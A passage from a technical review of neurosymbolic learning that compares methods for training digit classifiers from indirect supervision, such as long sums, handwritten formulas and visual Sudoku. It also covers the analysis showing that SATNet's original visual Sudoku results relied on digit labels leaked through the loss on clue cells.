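Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (November 2026) also included 100-digit numbers in their comparison in *CASPER*, where DeepSoftLog led with 28.0% and their own method reached 13.8%. But they trained with full supervision, so these figures don't show what a network can learn from totals alone. Their paper does show how much the form of the task matters. When the label was the plain sum of many single digits, DeepSoftLog timed out beyond 16 digits, because its program for carries doesn't directly apply. A program for that task could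 keep a running total instead. For 1,024 digits, the total has at most 9,217 possible values, which is far more than the two a carry can take but still manageable.

### Searching with guaranteed bounds

Many rules have no summary like the carry, and even when one exists, somebody has to find it and write the program. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that can work with any program for the rule. It fixes one digit at a time and abandons a set of readings as soon as the program shows that they all give the wrong answer. In the example with 63, units digits of 8 and 0 would make the total end in 8, so the search drops every reading with those digits without checking the tens.

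If the search stops early, it still gives lower and upper bounds on the likelihood. Suppose it has rejected both wrong pairs of units digits and has finished with all readings in which the units are 8 and 5. It has found one reading that fits, with probability 0.227, and has not yet examined readings with a total probability of 0.12. The likelihood therefore lies between 0.227 and 0.347, and its true value is 0.27.

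With a complete search, this method got 83% of totals right at N = 4, whereas DeepProbLog failed to finish at N = 3. Stopping the search at a time limit gave almost the same accuracy at N = 4 and cut the reasoning time per example from 6.1 seconds to 0.27. At N = 8, only the version with a time limit finished, with an accuracy of 72% and a standard deviation of 26 points. Accuracy stayed at zero when the limit was too short to resolve most examples, then jumped, and longer limits barely improved it.

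These accuracies are lower than the others for N = 4 because Valentin and colleagues trained only briefly. A-NeSI reached at most 66% under the same conditions but over 92% in its original experiments, so the comparison mainly shows which method learns faster.

### Keeping the best explanations, or sampling them

Scallop keeps only the most probable explanations for each total. It did well at N = 4 when it kept three, but timed out at N = 15. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that the best explanations are hard to find while the network is still uncertain about most digits.

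Keeping only one explanation is much riskier. When Seibt and colleagues did this, average accuracy at N = 4 fell from 93% to 33%, with a standard deviation of 33 points, and at N = 100 it was zero. The large spread at N = 4 means some runs learned and others did so very little. Up to 10,000 pairs of four-digit numbers can have the same total, so early in training the most probable pair is almost certainly wrong. The network then trains on that pair's digits as if they were correct.

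Sampling replaces the full list with random draws from the network's probabilities. In the simplest version, the learner draws a complete set of digits and uses it only if the digits give the right total. An untrained network needs at least 10,000 draws on average for one success at N = 4, and at least 10¹⁵ at N = 15. The sampling version of DeepProofLog avoids these failed draws by excluding, at each step, the digits that can no longer lead to the right total. It then corrects for no longer drawing from the network's own probabilities. It worked well up to N = 15 but got nothing right at N = 100. EXAL also draws only sets of digits that give the right total, and weights each set by its probability under the network.

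The figures for these methods at N = 15 depend on who ran them. Seibt and colleagues reran EXAL and A-NeSI with the original settings and got 62.6% and 55.9%, well below the 73.3% and 75.9% in the table. Their exact method reached 74.9% in the same set-up.

### Training a network to do the inference

A-NeSI trains a second network to predict the total from the digit probabilities, and uses it in place of the exact calculation. Training this prediction network requires no images. The program generates random digit probabilities, draws digits from them and adds the resulting numbers, and the prediction network trains on these probabilities and totals. Since the program can generate as many examples as needed, the prediction network is not limited to the 2,000 totals in the real training data.

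For each real example, the digit classifier produces its probabilities, the prediction network uses them to predict the total, and the error flows back through the prediction network into the classifier. The prediction network produces the total one digit at a time, which avoids needing a separate output for each of the roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ possible totals at N = 15.

The random probabilities were essential. When Van Krieken and colleagues trained the prediction network only on probabilities that the classifier had produced for real images, accuracy fell to 44.6% at N = 4 and to almost zero at N = 15. An untrained classifier gives nearly the same probabilities for every image, so the prediction network learned to ignore them and then had no useful gradient to pass back.

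The prediction network doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful for training. At N = 15, it predicted the total correctly only 54.7% of the time, but a program that added the digits read by the trained classifier got 75.9% of totals right. The prediction network was not needed at test time.

### Handwritten formulas

Formulas add difficulty because the network also has to recognise the operators, and changing an operator can change the result completely. *Closed Loop Neural-Symbolic Learning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Hand-Written Formula (HWF) dataset for this task. The learner gets images of the symbols and the result of the formula, but no labels for the symbols. The rules of arithmetic are built in.

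According to *Softened Symbol Grounding for Neuro-symbolic Systems* (2024), the formulas contain one to seven symbols, drawn from the digits 1 to 9 and the four basic operators. The short formulas make the task easier than it looks, because a one-symbol formula is just a digit and its result is an ordinary digit label. To avoid leaking labels, the paper used only seven-symbol formulas, 6,000 for training and 1,200 for testing.

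Four digits and three operators can form 419,904 formulas, and only a small share of them give any particular result. Before HWF, researchers usually trained such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries readings and gets a reward for those that give the right result. The standard algorithm, REINFORCE, makes successful readings more probable and learns nothing from a reading with zero reward. Early in training, nearly every reading fails, so learning is slow. Li and colleagues note that such methods sometimes don't work at all unless the network has first trained on labelled symbols.

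### Abductive learning

Abductive learning uses wrong readings too, by working out what the symbols should have been. Suppose the images show 2 + 3 × 4 and the result is 14. One round of training has three steps:

1. The network reads the images. It mistakes the 3 for an 8 and reads 2 + 8 × 4, which is 34.
2. A reasoning program looks for the smallest change that would make the result 14.
3. The network trains on the corrected symbols as if they were true labels, and the process starts again with the improved network.

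In this example, the program can get 14 by changing one symbol in either of two ways. It can change the 8 to a 3, which is correct, or the × to a +, since 2 + 8 + 4 is also 14. It chooses between them using the network's probabilities. Suppose the network gave the second digit a probability of 0.5 of being an 8 and 0.4 of being a 3, and the second operator 0.7 of being × and 0.2 of being +. Then 2 + 3 × 4 is 2.8 times as probable as 2 + 8 + 4, and the program chooses correctly. If the probabilities of × and + had been closer together, the network might have trained on a multiplication sign labelled as a plus.

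If these were the only two candidates, the marginal likelihood loss would give 74% of the credit to the correct reading and 26% to the other. Seibt and colleagues point out that abductive learning uses probabilities only to decide which symbols to correct, while the reasoning itself is deterministic. The practical advantage is that any logic program can do the correcting.

Which correction the program picks doesn't always matter. *Deciphering Raw Data in Neuro-Symbolic Learning with Provable Guarantees* (2023) compared four strategies on examples with only two or three handwritten Boolean symbols: picking a correction at random, picking the most probable, picking the one closest to the network's reading, and averaging over all of them. All four reached over 98% accuracy. With so few possible corrections, the right label comes up often enough to outweigh the wrong ones over many examples.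 In the long sums of Seibt and colleagues, where thousands of explanations fit each total, using only the best one usually failed.

### Searching back from the result

Li and colleagues' method, back-search, finds corrections without trying every possible formula. It first makes sure that the reading is a valid formula. With 13 possible symbols in each of seven positions, there are about 63 million possible strings, and fewer than 1% of them alternate properly between digits and operators. A grammar excludes the rest, and the program starts from the most probable valid formula.

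It then arranges the formula as a tree and works down from the result. For 2 + 8 × 4 with the result 14, the search goes as follows:

- If only the first digit is wrong, it must be 14 − 32 = −18, which is not a digit.
- If only the first operator is wrong, no other operator between 2 and 32 gives 14.
- If the mistake is in 8 × 4, that part must equal 12 instead of 32.
- Within that part, the 8 could be a 3, or the × could be a +. The 4 would have to be 1.5, which is impossible.

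The search uses the network's probabilities to choose which part of the tree to examine first, so it tends to start where the network's confidence was lowest. It returns the first valid correction it finds.

Some formulas contain more than one mistake, so no single change can repair them. For these, Li and colleagues repeat the search several times and mix in random changes to the symbols. They interpret the procedure as a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that draw samples by making a long series of small random changes. Under this interpretation, back-search approximately maximises the likelihood of the result, much like the sampling methods for long sums. On HWF, back-search was more accurate than reinforcement learning, learned faster and needed less data.

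A sampler that makes small changes has difficulty moving between valid readings that are far apart. To get from 2 + 8 + 4 to 2 + 3 × 4, it has to change two symbols, but changing only the operator gives 34 and changing only the digit gives 9, both of which are wrong. *Softened Symbol Grounding for Neuro-symbolic Systems* leaves out the third and fifth symbols when proposing a change, then looks for digits in those positions that restore the correct result. It also starts with a looser distribution over possible readings and gradually sharpens it, which makes training less likely to commit to a wrong reading early on. The paper reports significantly higher accuracy in reading symbols and calculating results than the methods it was compared with, including Li and colleagues'.

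*Dolphin* (2024) uses an idea closer to the carry. Its program reads a formula from left to right and works out each multiplication or division as soon as it has both numbers. It then needs only the result, so it can treat both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 as 12. This reduces the number of cases, but a partial result can take many more values than a carry, including fractions.

### Equations marked correct or incorrect

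Handwritten equation decipherment uses even less informative labels. The images show an equation in binary numbers, such as 0 + 1 = 1 or 1 + 1 = 1, and the label indicates only whether it is correct. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018) describes an early version, and Dai and colleagues made the task widely known in 2019 as a demonstration of abductive learning. *ChatABL* (2023) relates it to the decoding of the Mayan calendar, where scholars had to work out the number signs and the calculations together.

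The learner knows the general structure of an equation but has to discover the type of calculation as well as the symbols. It looks for a rule and readings of the symbols that make the equations labelled "correct" true and the others false. A "correct" label is much more informative than an "incorrect" one. If the calculation is ordinary binary addition, only three equations with five symbols are correct: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 + 0 = 1. With four possible symbols in each position, there are 1,024 possible readings. A "correct" label narrows these to three, while an "incorrect" label leaves 1,021.

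When the rule is also unknown, the labels cannot fully determine the names of the digits. A learner could swap 0 and 1 everywhere, including in its rule, and judge every equation exactly as before, so the names don't matter for this task. The 2018 experiments included a version that replaced 0 and 1 with randomly chosen characters.

The 2018 paper reports that the network got better at recognising symbols during training, although it had no symbol labels. The model could also judge equations of lengths that were not in the training data. A system with an explicit rule has much less difficulty with length, because it can apply the same rule to as many digits as the equation contains.

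### Formulas longer than those in training

The HINT dataset ("Handwritten arithmetic with INTegers") was first released in 2021. As in HWF, the learner gets images of a formula along with its result, but it also has to learn the order of operations and what each operator does. Some test formulas are longer than any in training or involve larger numbers.

The researchers tested recurrent networks, transformers and GPT-3. These models had trouble with longer formulas and larger numbers, and more training data or larger networks helped little. GPT-3 did much better when prompted to work step by step. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

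A model with a built-in calculator doesn't have to learn any of this, and longer formulas mainly give it more symbols to misread. If it reads 99% of symbols correctly, it should read about 93% of seven-symbol formulas and 74% of 30-symbol formulas without a mistake.

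## Sudoku grids whose clues are images

In visual Sudoku, the learner has to work out the rules as well as the digits. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, and each row, each column and each of the nine 3-by-3 boxes must contain every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. A puzzle starts with some cells filled in, and in the visual version these clues are MNIST images. The learner trains on puzzles paired with their completed grids in ordinary numerals. It isn't told that digits can't repeat or which cells form a row, column or box.

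A completed grid has a numeral in every cell, including the clue cells. The answer label should cover only the blank cells, because a numeral for a clue cell is a digit label for the image there. The first system reported to succeed at this task was trained on labels that also covered the clue cells, and its success depended on those extra labels.

### SATNet

The system was SATNet, which Po-Wei Wang, Priya Donti, Bryan Wilder and Zico Kolter published in 2019. It is a solver that works as a layer of a neural network and learns its own rules. A digit classifier reads the clue images, and SATNet fills in the blank cells.

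SATNet describes a grid with 729 yes/no statements, such as "cell 1 is a 5". Its rules are clauses, each of which joins statements or their negations with "or". For example, "cell 1 is not a 5, or cell 2 is not a 5" keeps two 5s out of the start of the first row. Each cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others, which makes 810 pairs of cells, so the ban on repeated digits takes 7,290 clauses of this kind. Given a set of clauses, the solver looks for the truth values that satisfy as many of them as possible, a problem known as MAXSAT:

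choose v₁, …, vₙ to maximise the number of clauses j in which s_ij × v_i > 0 for at least one i

Here v_i is 1 if statement i is true and −1 if it is false. The number s_ij is 1 if clause j contains statement i, −1 if it contains the negation, and 0 if it contains neither.

Gradient descent needs quantities that can change gradually, so SATNet lets each s_ij be any real number and replaces each v_i with a vector of length 1. Gradient descent can then use the error in the completed grid to adjust the clauses, which start out random, and, through the clue cells, the digit classifier.

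The developers trained SATNet on 9,000 puzzles and tested it on 1,000, with an average of 36.2 clues per puzzle. It solved 98.3% of the test puzzles with numeral clues and 63.2% with image clues. The developers calculated the best possible score with images as 74.8%. Their classifier design reads 99.2% of single MNIST digits correctly when trained with digit labels, and it has to read every clue in a puzzle, so the chance of reading them all correctly is 0.992^36.2, or about 0.748. By this standard, SATNet seemed to have learned both the rules and the digits from completed grids alone.

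### Digit labels in the loss

Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, which they first presented in 2020, found digit labels in the training signal. The original code computed the loss over all 81 cells. Write zᵢ for the model's output in cell i, yᵢ for the numeral in the completed grid, and ℓ for the usual penalty for a mismatch (binary cross-entropy). The loss then splits into two sums:

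L = Σ ℓ(zᵢ, yᵢ) over clue cells + Σ ℓ(zᵢ, yᵢ) over blank cells

When the clues are numerals, the first sum does no harm, because SATNet copies each clue into its output unchanged, which makes zᵢ equal to yᵢ and the sum zero. When the clues are images, SATNet copies the classifier's reading of each image instead. The first sum then compares this reading with the true digit, which trains the classifier on digit labels in the ordinary way. With an average of 36.2 clues per puzzle, the training set supplied about 326,000 labels.

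Chang and colleagues reran the original code with ten random seeds, which set the starting weights. They then repeated the experiment with the clue cells masked, so that only the second sum remained. When the clues were numerals, masking made no difference, and SATNet still solved 97.6% of test puzzles. With images, the original code averaged 11.9%, while the masked version scored 0% and its classifier never read digits better than chance.

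Even with the leaked labels, eight of the ten seeds failed completely. The other two reached 93.2% and 91.7% on the training puzzles. Average test accuracy over all ten seeds was 11.9%, which implies that these two solved about 60% of the test puzzles, close to the published 63.2%. In both runs, the model solved no puzzles for the first few passes through the data, while the classifier learned to read digits using the leaked labels. Once the classifier worked reasonably well, the SATNet layer began to learn to solve puzzles. In most of the failed runs, the classifier took much longer to learn, and the SATNet layer never made use of it.

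The failures on some random seeds had a simpler cause than the 0% accuracy without leaked labels. In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) corrected a small bug in the gradient calculation and took the clue readings directly from the classifier instead of from SATNet's copy of them. The values are the same either way, but the gradients differ. With these two changes, SATNet reliably solved about 66.5% of the puzzles when it had the leaked labels, but it still solved none without them.

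### Why the blank cells determine the clues

Despite the score of 0%, the answers for the blank cells contain enough information to identify the clues. This is easiest to see if the rules are known. Suppose the answers for the blank cells in a row are 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9. The four clues in that row must be 3, 5, 7 and 8 in some order. If one of these clues has blank cells in its column whose answers are 3 and 7, and a blank cell in its box whose answer is 8, it must be a 5, so the completed grid in effect gives it a digit label.

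How often this happens depends on the number of clues. A wrong digit remains possible for a clue only if every cell containing that digit in the clue's row, column and box is also a clue. By a rough calculation that assumes clues are scattered at random, about 30% of the clues in a 36-clue puzzle have only one candidate, compared with about 80% in a 17-clue puzzle. Puzzles with fewer clues therefore give more information about the images, although they are harder to solve.

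The remaining ambiguity disappears over many puzzles. Any relabelling that fits must map the set of clue digits in each row to itself. A classifier that reads 3s as 5s therefore fails on any row with a 3 among its clues and a 5 in a blank cell. Among thousands of puzzles, there is such a row for every pair of digits, so only the intended labelling fits.

SATNet has to learn the rules as well as the digits, but it can't make up for misnamed digits by learning wrong rules, because it uses the same statements for clues and answers. Suppose the classifier swaps 3 and 5. A clue that shows a 3 in cell 1 now makes "cell 1 is a 5" true, so keeping another 3 out of cell 2 would require a clause that forbids a 5 in cell 1 next to a 3 in cell 2. But in other puzzles both cells are blank and the correct answer is a 5 followed by a 3, which this clause would forbid. The numerals given for the blank cells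 determine how the answers are named, and the clues must use the same names because the clauses apply to both. If the label showed only that a grid was valid, all 362,880 ways of naming nine digits would fit equally well.

All this assumes that the classifier reads images of the same digit in the same way everywhere. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) describes networks that did not meet this assumption. They were trained on 250 4-by-4 boards filled with photographs of aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats, with the Sudoku rules supplied. When every board had one photograph labelled with its correct class, all eight runs learned the four classes. When only a fifth of the boards had a labelled photograph, six of the eight runs satisfied every rule and got every labelled photograph right, but used the wrong class names on the other boards. The networks had presumably memorised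 the fifty boards with a labelled photograph as exceptions. This is less likely with visual Sudoku puzzles, because about 45 cells in every grid have a numeral.

### Learning names and rules at the same time

Since the digits are identifiable, the 0% result must come from a failure in training. At the start, the classifier's readings are arbitrary and the clauses are random. The clauses can't improve until the readings are informative, which in turn requires roughly correct clauses. The leaked labels avoided this problem by training the classifier independently of the clauses.

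Supplying the rules also breaks it. The experiments in *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) used the SATNet puzzles without the leak but built in the Sudoku rules. An exact marginal likelihood is out of reach, because a grid has 9⁸¹ possible fillings, of which about 6.67 × 10²¹ are valid. A crude approximation treats the 810 pairs of cells as independent and multiplies the probabilities that each pair differs:

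P ≈ Π (1 − Σ pᵢ(k) × pⱼ(k)), with the sum over the digits k and the product over all pairs i, j

This can be a very poor estimate of the true probability, but classifiers trained with it still read close to 99% of digits correctly, about as well as those trained with more careful methods. The formula may explain this. When clue i is paired with a blank cell that contains a 4, the factor is 1 − pᵢ(4), so training lowers the probability that the clue is a 4. Such factors from a clue's row, column and box rule out most of the wrong digits without reasoning about the whole grid.

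Partial knowledge of the rules may not be enough to solve image puzzles without clue labels. An earlier model, the recurrent relational network, has built-in connections between cells that share a row, column or box, but it has to learn that connected cells can't hold the same digit. It solves nearly all puzzles when the clues are numerals. *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) reports that it solved none when the clues were images without labels.

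Rules can also come from a pretrained model. In *Think-Verify-Revise* (2026), a vision-language model generated rules for boards in three sets of handwritten characters, and all three results were logically equivalent to the ban on repeats. The model's training data very likely included Sudoku, so this is closer to supplying the rules than to learning them. The experiment also used boards labelled only as valid or invalid, which is a different task from filling in a grid from its clues.

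### The MNIST mapping test

Chang and colleagues designed a much simpler test of whether a solver layer can learn together with a classifier. The input is one MNIST image and the correct output is its digit. The classifier must assign the image one of ten internal symbols, and the solver layer must then learn which symbol goes with which digit. Each task is easy on its own, so the researchers proposed 99% accuracy as the pass mark.

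The internal symbols are not assigned to digits in advance. If the classifier labels every 3 as "symbol 7", the solver layer only has to learn that symbol 7 means 3, so all 3,628,800 ways of pairing ten symbols with ten digits work equally well. Training is difficult because the classifier and the solver layer have to learn the same pairing.

SATNet often failed to do this. When the classifier and the SATNet layer learned at the same rate (0.001), nine of ten runs did no better than chance and accuracy averaged 19.9%. With two ordinary network layers in place of SATNet, accuracy averaged 72.1% and three runs failed. When the classifier learned a hundred times more slowly than the SATNet layer, accuracy rose to 96.3% and no run failed. Perhaps a fast classifier keeps changing its symbols before the SATNet layer can learn what they mean. A different optimiser for the classifier raised accuracy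 to 98.6%, and replacing its softmax with independent outputs raised it to 99.1%. Too few clauses, or too many of the extra variables that SATNet uses as working memory, could make training fail altogether.

The mapping test is far easier than visual Sudoku, because every image comes with a label that depends on that image alone. Every model that Chang and colleagues tried on the masked Sudoku task failed, so passing the mapping test doesn't show that a solver can solve puzzles. The test is also little use for evaluating a model without a separate symbol layer because, as they point out, such a model can learn the output labels directly, which is ordinary digit classification.

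### Sorting the images first

Topan and colleagues avoided the deadlock by sorting the images before training on any puzzles. InfoGAN, a generative network, grouped the digit images by shape into nine clusters without using labels, and placed about 96% of them correctly. A smaller classifier then learned to reproduce the clusters. At this point the model could distinguish a 3 from a 5, but nothing linked each cluster to a particular digit, so its matched accuracy was high and its digit accuracy was arbitrary.

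The puzzles supplied the names. SATNet trained on the cluster numbers and predicted a cluster for each blank cell. For every cluster i and numeral j, Topan and colleagues compared the blank cells that the model assigned to cluster i with the blank cells that contained j:

P_ij = exp(−mismatch between cluster i and numeral j)

P_ij is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a poor one. The grounding loss is 1 minus the average of each cluster's highest P_ij, so it is zero when every cluster matches one numeral perfectly. In practice, a smoother function replaces the maximum.

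In this phase the model got only 22.3% of cells right, compared with about 11% for guessing. That was enough to match each cluster to its numeral, because the evidence adds up over thousands of puzzles. Topan and colleagues then kept these matches fixed and trained the whole model with an ordinary loss on the blank cells.

The final model read 98.9% of clues correctly and solved 64.8% of puzzles, nearly as many as SATNet with leaked labels. If misreadings are independent, the model reads every clue correctly in 67% of puzzles (0.989^36.2). SATNet solves about 97% of puzzles when the clues are given as numerals, and multiplying these two rates gives 65%. Misread clues therefore explain most of the failures.

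The method's later steps failed when clustering accuracy was below about 88%, as it was in four of ten InfoGAN runs. MNIST digits form unusually clear clusters, so the method might not work on images that differ more in style than in meaning. When Yang and colleagues trained the solver on harder puzzles, with 17 to 34 clues, it read 74% of clues correctly but solved none of the puzzles.

### The Recurrent Transformer

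Yang and colleagues' own model learned the digits and the rules together, with no clustering and no separate solver. Each of the 81 cells starts as a vector computed from its image, and blank cells use an image of a 0. An attention block, which lets every cell take in information from all the others, updates these vectors 32 times in training and 64 times in testing. After each update, an output layer predicts a digit for every cell, but the loss includes only the predictions for blank cells.

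The table compares models on the original SATNet test puzzles.

| Model | Clues read correctly | Whole grids correct |
|---|---|---|
| SATNet, leaked labels, corrected code | 99.0% | 66.5% |
| SATNet, clue cells masked | 11.6% | 0% |
| SATNet with clustering and grounding loss | 98.9% | 64.8% |
| Recurrent Transformer | 99.77% | 93.5% |

On the harder puzzles, the Recurrent Transformer read 99.36% of clues correctly and solved about 75% of grids after training on 9,000 puzzles. With numerals instead of images, the same design solved 82%, so most of its failures came from solving the puzzles rather than misreading the clues. After training on 180,000 puzzles, it solved 89.5% of grids with image clues.

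On the harder puzzles, the model made little progress for about 85 passes through the data. Then its clue reading and its solving improved together, whereas SATNet with leaked labels learned to read first and solve later. Clue reading reached 99.36% accuracy after 143 passes. With clue labels, the same model reached 99.46% after one pass. Labels therefore made learning much faster but hardly affected the final accuracy on clues, and the model trained without them ended up solving slightly more grids.

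The loss never checks what the model outputs for a clue cell, so the model could in principle put any digit there. It probably outputs the right one because the same attention block processes both clues and deduced digits. A 3 has to keep other 3s out of its row whether the model read it from an image or deduced it, so the simplest solution is to represent both kinds of 3 in the same way. The output layer has learned to label deduced 3s, so it then labels 3s read from images correctly too.

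In the version with numerals, Yang and colleagues also saw signs of the Sudoku rules in the model's attention. When the block had at least three attention heads, which can each draw information from different cells, separate heads attended to the row, the column and the box.

The clue accuracy of 99.77% reflects more than how well the model reads single images, because the model can also use the rest of the grid to decide whether an untidy digit is a 4 or a 9. The same convolutional design reaches about 99.2% on isolated digits, and Yang and colleagues knew of no simple network of this kind that reaches 99.77%. The model's errors also cluster, which suggests that it uses the grid. It misread about 83 clues (0.23%) in 1,000 test puzzles. If these errors were scattered at random, they would affect about 80 grids, but only 65 grids contained any.

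### Answers drawn as images

Some recent models receive the puzzle as one large picture and draw the completed grid as another. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026) used a grid of small identical units, each receiving information only from its immediate neighbours. Information about a clue has to travel across the picture step by step, so the model ran for 1,024 steps. It solved 87.8% of puzzles like those in its training set, but only 18.9% of harder ones, even with three times as many steps. A version that worked with numerals instead of pictures solved 66.1% of puzzles harder than its training puzzles in a single run, so working with pictures probably made generalisation more difficult.

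A score for whole grids doesn't show whether such a model misread the clues or failed to solve the puzzle. *LoopSight* (2026) shows six examples of mistakes by an earlier model of this type, LoopViT. The digits it drew were legible and most of the errors were in blank cells, but in one example it also got a clue wrong. The examples were chosen to show the newer model's advantages, so they are weak evidence about how common each kind of error is.

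### Rules that repair misread clues

A model can also solve a puzzle correctly after misreading a clue. Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*, measured how often this happens. Their model learns explicit rules, in the form of a 9-by-9 table of costs for each pair of cells. A high cost for "5 and 5" in two cells means that both should not contain a 5. Training adjusts the tables so that each cell's digit is predictable from the others:

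P(cell i contains k) is proportional to exp(−Σ cost_ij(k, yⱼ)), with the sum over all other cells j

This simple form of the method fails because the other eight digits in a row determine the ninth. Once the model has learned the rule for rows, its predictions are perfect, so training doesn't push it to learn the rules for columns and boxes. A solver needs all three, because in a real puzzle most of the row is blank. The E-PLL loss ("Emmental pseudo-loglikelihood", named after the cheese with holes) solves this by ignoring a random set of other cells in each prediction. After training on 100 puzzles with numerals as clues, the model recovered exactly the 810 correct pair rules and solved all 1,000 test puzzles, which had 17 clues each.

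When the clues are images, a convolutional network supplies further costs for each clue cell. The training grids give numerals for the puzzle's blank cells but not for its clues. An exact solver fills in the clues with the digits that give the lowest total cost, based on the rules learned so far, the network's current readings of the images and the numerals given. The model then trains on the completed grid, as in abductive learning. This takes one solver call per training puzzle, so the "solver-free" training in the paper's subtitle doesn't apply to this task, as Defresne and colleagues acknowledge.

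This arrangement avoids the deadlock that stopped SATNet, which predicts the blank cells from the clues alone and so learns nothing until it can read them. E-PLL also predicts blank cells from one another, so without reading any images it can learn that their numerals never repeat within a row, column or box. Training started with 17-clue puzzles because they have the fewest cells to fill in, and the solver is slow while the rules are still nearly random. These puzzles also provide the most numerals for learning the rules.

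The table shows results on puzzles with 17 to 34 clues. The ranges include the published figures and reruns by Defresne and colleagues. The second method, which Zenan Li and colleagues published in 2023, also learns explicit constraints.

| Method | Digits read correctly | Grids correct without changing readings | Grids correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Transformer | 99.4% | 74.8% | 59.0–75.6% |
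| Zenan Li and colleagues | 99.6–99.7% | 90.7–93.1% | 92.2–94.4% |
| E-PLL | 98.8% | 69.3–72.9% | 92.1–93.4% |

The clues had no labels, as the description of the experiment makes clear, although the original heading of these results uses the term "grounded" for the task, which usually means that the clues are labelled.

E-PLL had the lowest digit accuracy, but its final score of 93.3%, reported by Defresne and colleagues, was close to the best. Puzzles have 25.5 clues on average, so with a digit accuracy of 98.8%, about 74% of them have no misread clue. The model solved roughly that share without changing any readings, and the solver then repaired about three quarters of the remaining grids.

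Suppose the classifier gives an untidy 4 a probability of 0.55 of being a 9 and 0.44 of being a 4. It gives another clue in the same row a probability of 0.99 of being a 9. A row can't contain two 9s, so the solver has to change one. Changing the first to a 4 makes the combined reading only 20% less probable, while changing the second makes it at least 99 times less probable, so the solver correctly changes the first.

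SATNet can rarely recover from a misread clue, because it treats its clues as fixed. Topan and colleagues gave it puzzles in numerals, with one deliberate error in each, and it solved 3.2% of those that still had a solution and none of the others. The 74.8% limit that SATNet's developers gave is therefore not strict, as Topan and colleagues point out, though it is a good approximation for SATNet. It does not apply to models that can revise their readings. *CASPER* describes a method that has the ban on repeated digits built in and recovered from almost 95% of the classifier's errors on the SATNet puzzles.

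Some misread clues do not cause a contradiction. A Sudoku needs at least 17 clues to have a single solution, so removing any clue from a 17-clue puzzle allows at least one other solution. That solution must have a different digit in that clue's cell, since otherwise it would have solved the original puzzle too. If the classifier reads the clue as that digit, the puzzle still has a valid solution, and a solver with perfect rules will return a wrong grid. Extra clues make such cases rarer, but the classifier then has more images to misread.

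The repairs change the grid but leave the classifier unchanged, so it still misreads about one digit in 80. An adding program that used the same classifier would have no rows or columns to help it correct the misreadings.

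## Consistency checks: valid boards, matching pairs and letter statistics

A Sudoku solver can correct a misread clue because a repeated digit is always an error. Some experiments train a network using only this check. The network gets a board with an image in every cell and a label for whether the board is valid, but no numerals for the images. With enough boards, it can learn to tell the digits apart, but it can't learn which numeral each one represents.

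### Boards marked valid or invalid

Most of these experiments use 4-by-4 boards, in which each row, column and 2-by-2 box must contain each of the digits 1 to 4 once. Suppose that a shared classifier gives each digit a single label and judges every board correctly. It must give different digits different labels, because each row of a valid board contains all four digits and would otherwise appear to contain a repeat. Every such labelling works, because validity depends only on which cells contain the same digit. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 of these labellings for a 4-by-4 board and 362,880 for a 9-by-9 board, however many boards the training set contains.

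If training picks one of the 24 namings at random, one digit in four gets its correct name on average. Nine of the namings get no digit right, eight get one right, six get two and one gets all four. A classifier that tells the shapes apart perfectly can therefore have a digit accuracy of 0%, 25%, 50% or 100%, depending on the naming.

A "valid" label is otherwise very informative. Sixteen images have about 4.3 billion possible readings, of which only 288 are valid boards. Because the four digits can be renamed in 24 ways, these boards reduce to 12 patterns, each a different way of dividing the 16 cells into four sets of matching digits. A "valid" label means that all 56 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box show different digits, while an "invalid" label means only that at least one of these pairs matches.

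*Softened Symbol Grounding for Neuro-symbolic Systems* applied its method for handwritten formulas to these boards too. For each training board, the method keeps one valid reading as a set of provisional labels and regularly proposes another. To make a proposal, it takes the digits in two diagonally opposite boxes, swaps two of them, and has a solver fill in the other eight cells. Over many proposals, it should select each valid reading z with a probability Q(z) that depends on the network's own probability P(z):

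Q(z) is proportional to P(z)^(1/γ)

The number γ is called the temperature. Suppose there are only two valid readings, and the network gives one four times the probability of the other. At γ = 1, the method selects the more probable reading 80% of the time, which matches its share of the credit under the marginal likelihood loss. At γ = 2 this falls to 67%, and at γ = 0.5 it rises to 94%. As with formulas, training starts at γ = 1 and gradually lowers the temperature. A second phase then trains only on boards that the network already reads as valid.

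The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test boards that each method got right. The last two rows are for one of the three cooling schedules in the paper.

| Training boards | 50 | 100 | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss with sampling | 5.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Search by swapping two digits | 24.3 | 49.5 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| Softened grounding, first phase | 33.6 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 89.3 |
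| Softened grounding, both phases | 66.3 | 85.5 | 92.3 | 95.4 |

Guessing would have scored 50% if half the test boards had been invalid, so given the scores of zero, nearly all of them were probably valid. To accept 95.4% of valid boards, a classifier has to label about 99.7% of images consistently (0.997¹⁶ ≈ 0.954), though its labels need not match the true digits.

The paper points out that swapping two digits in a valid board gives another valid board, which makes it easy to get from one solution to another. This symmetry also means that the labels can't determine the names, and the method has no step for choosing them. The results cover only whole boards, for which the names don't matter. The symmetry may also explain the weaker results in the third row. If each swap exchanged two digits throughout the board, as the description suggests, it could never change which cells matched, so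 the search would stay within 24 of the 288 valid boards.

### One labelled image per digit

Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, extended this method and also measured digit accuracy. They fixed the names with four labelled images, one for each digit. (Three would have been enough, since the last digit has to take the remaining name.)

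Their network turns each image into a list of 64 numbers, which can be thought of as a point in space. They made nine slightly rotated, shifted or stretched copies of each labelled image and averaged the points for all ten versions. This average is the digit's prototype. Writing f(x) for the point of a new image x and z_c for the prototype of the digit c, the probability that x shows c is

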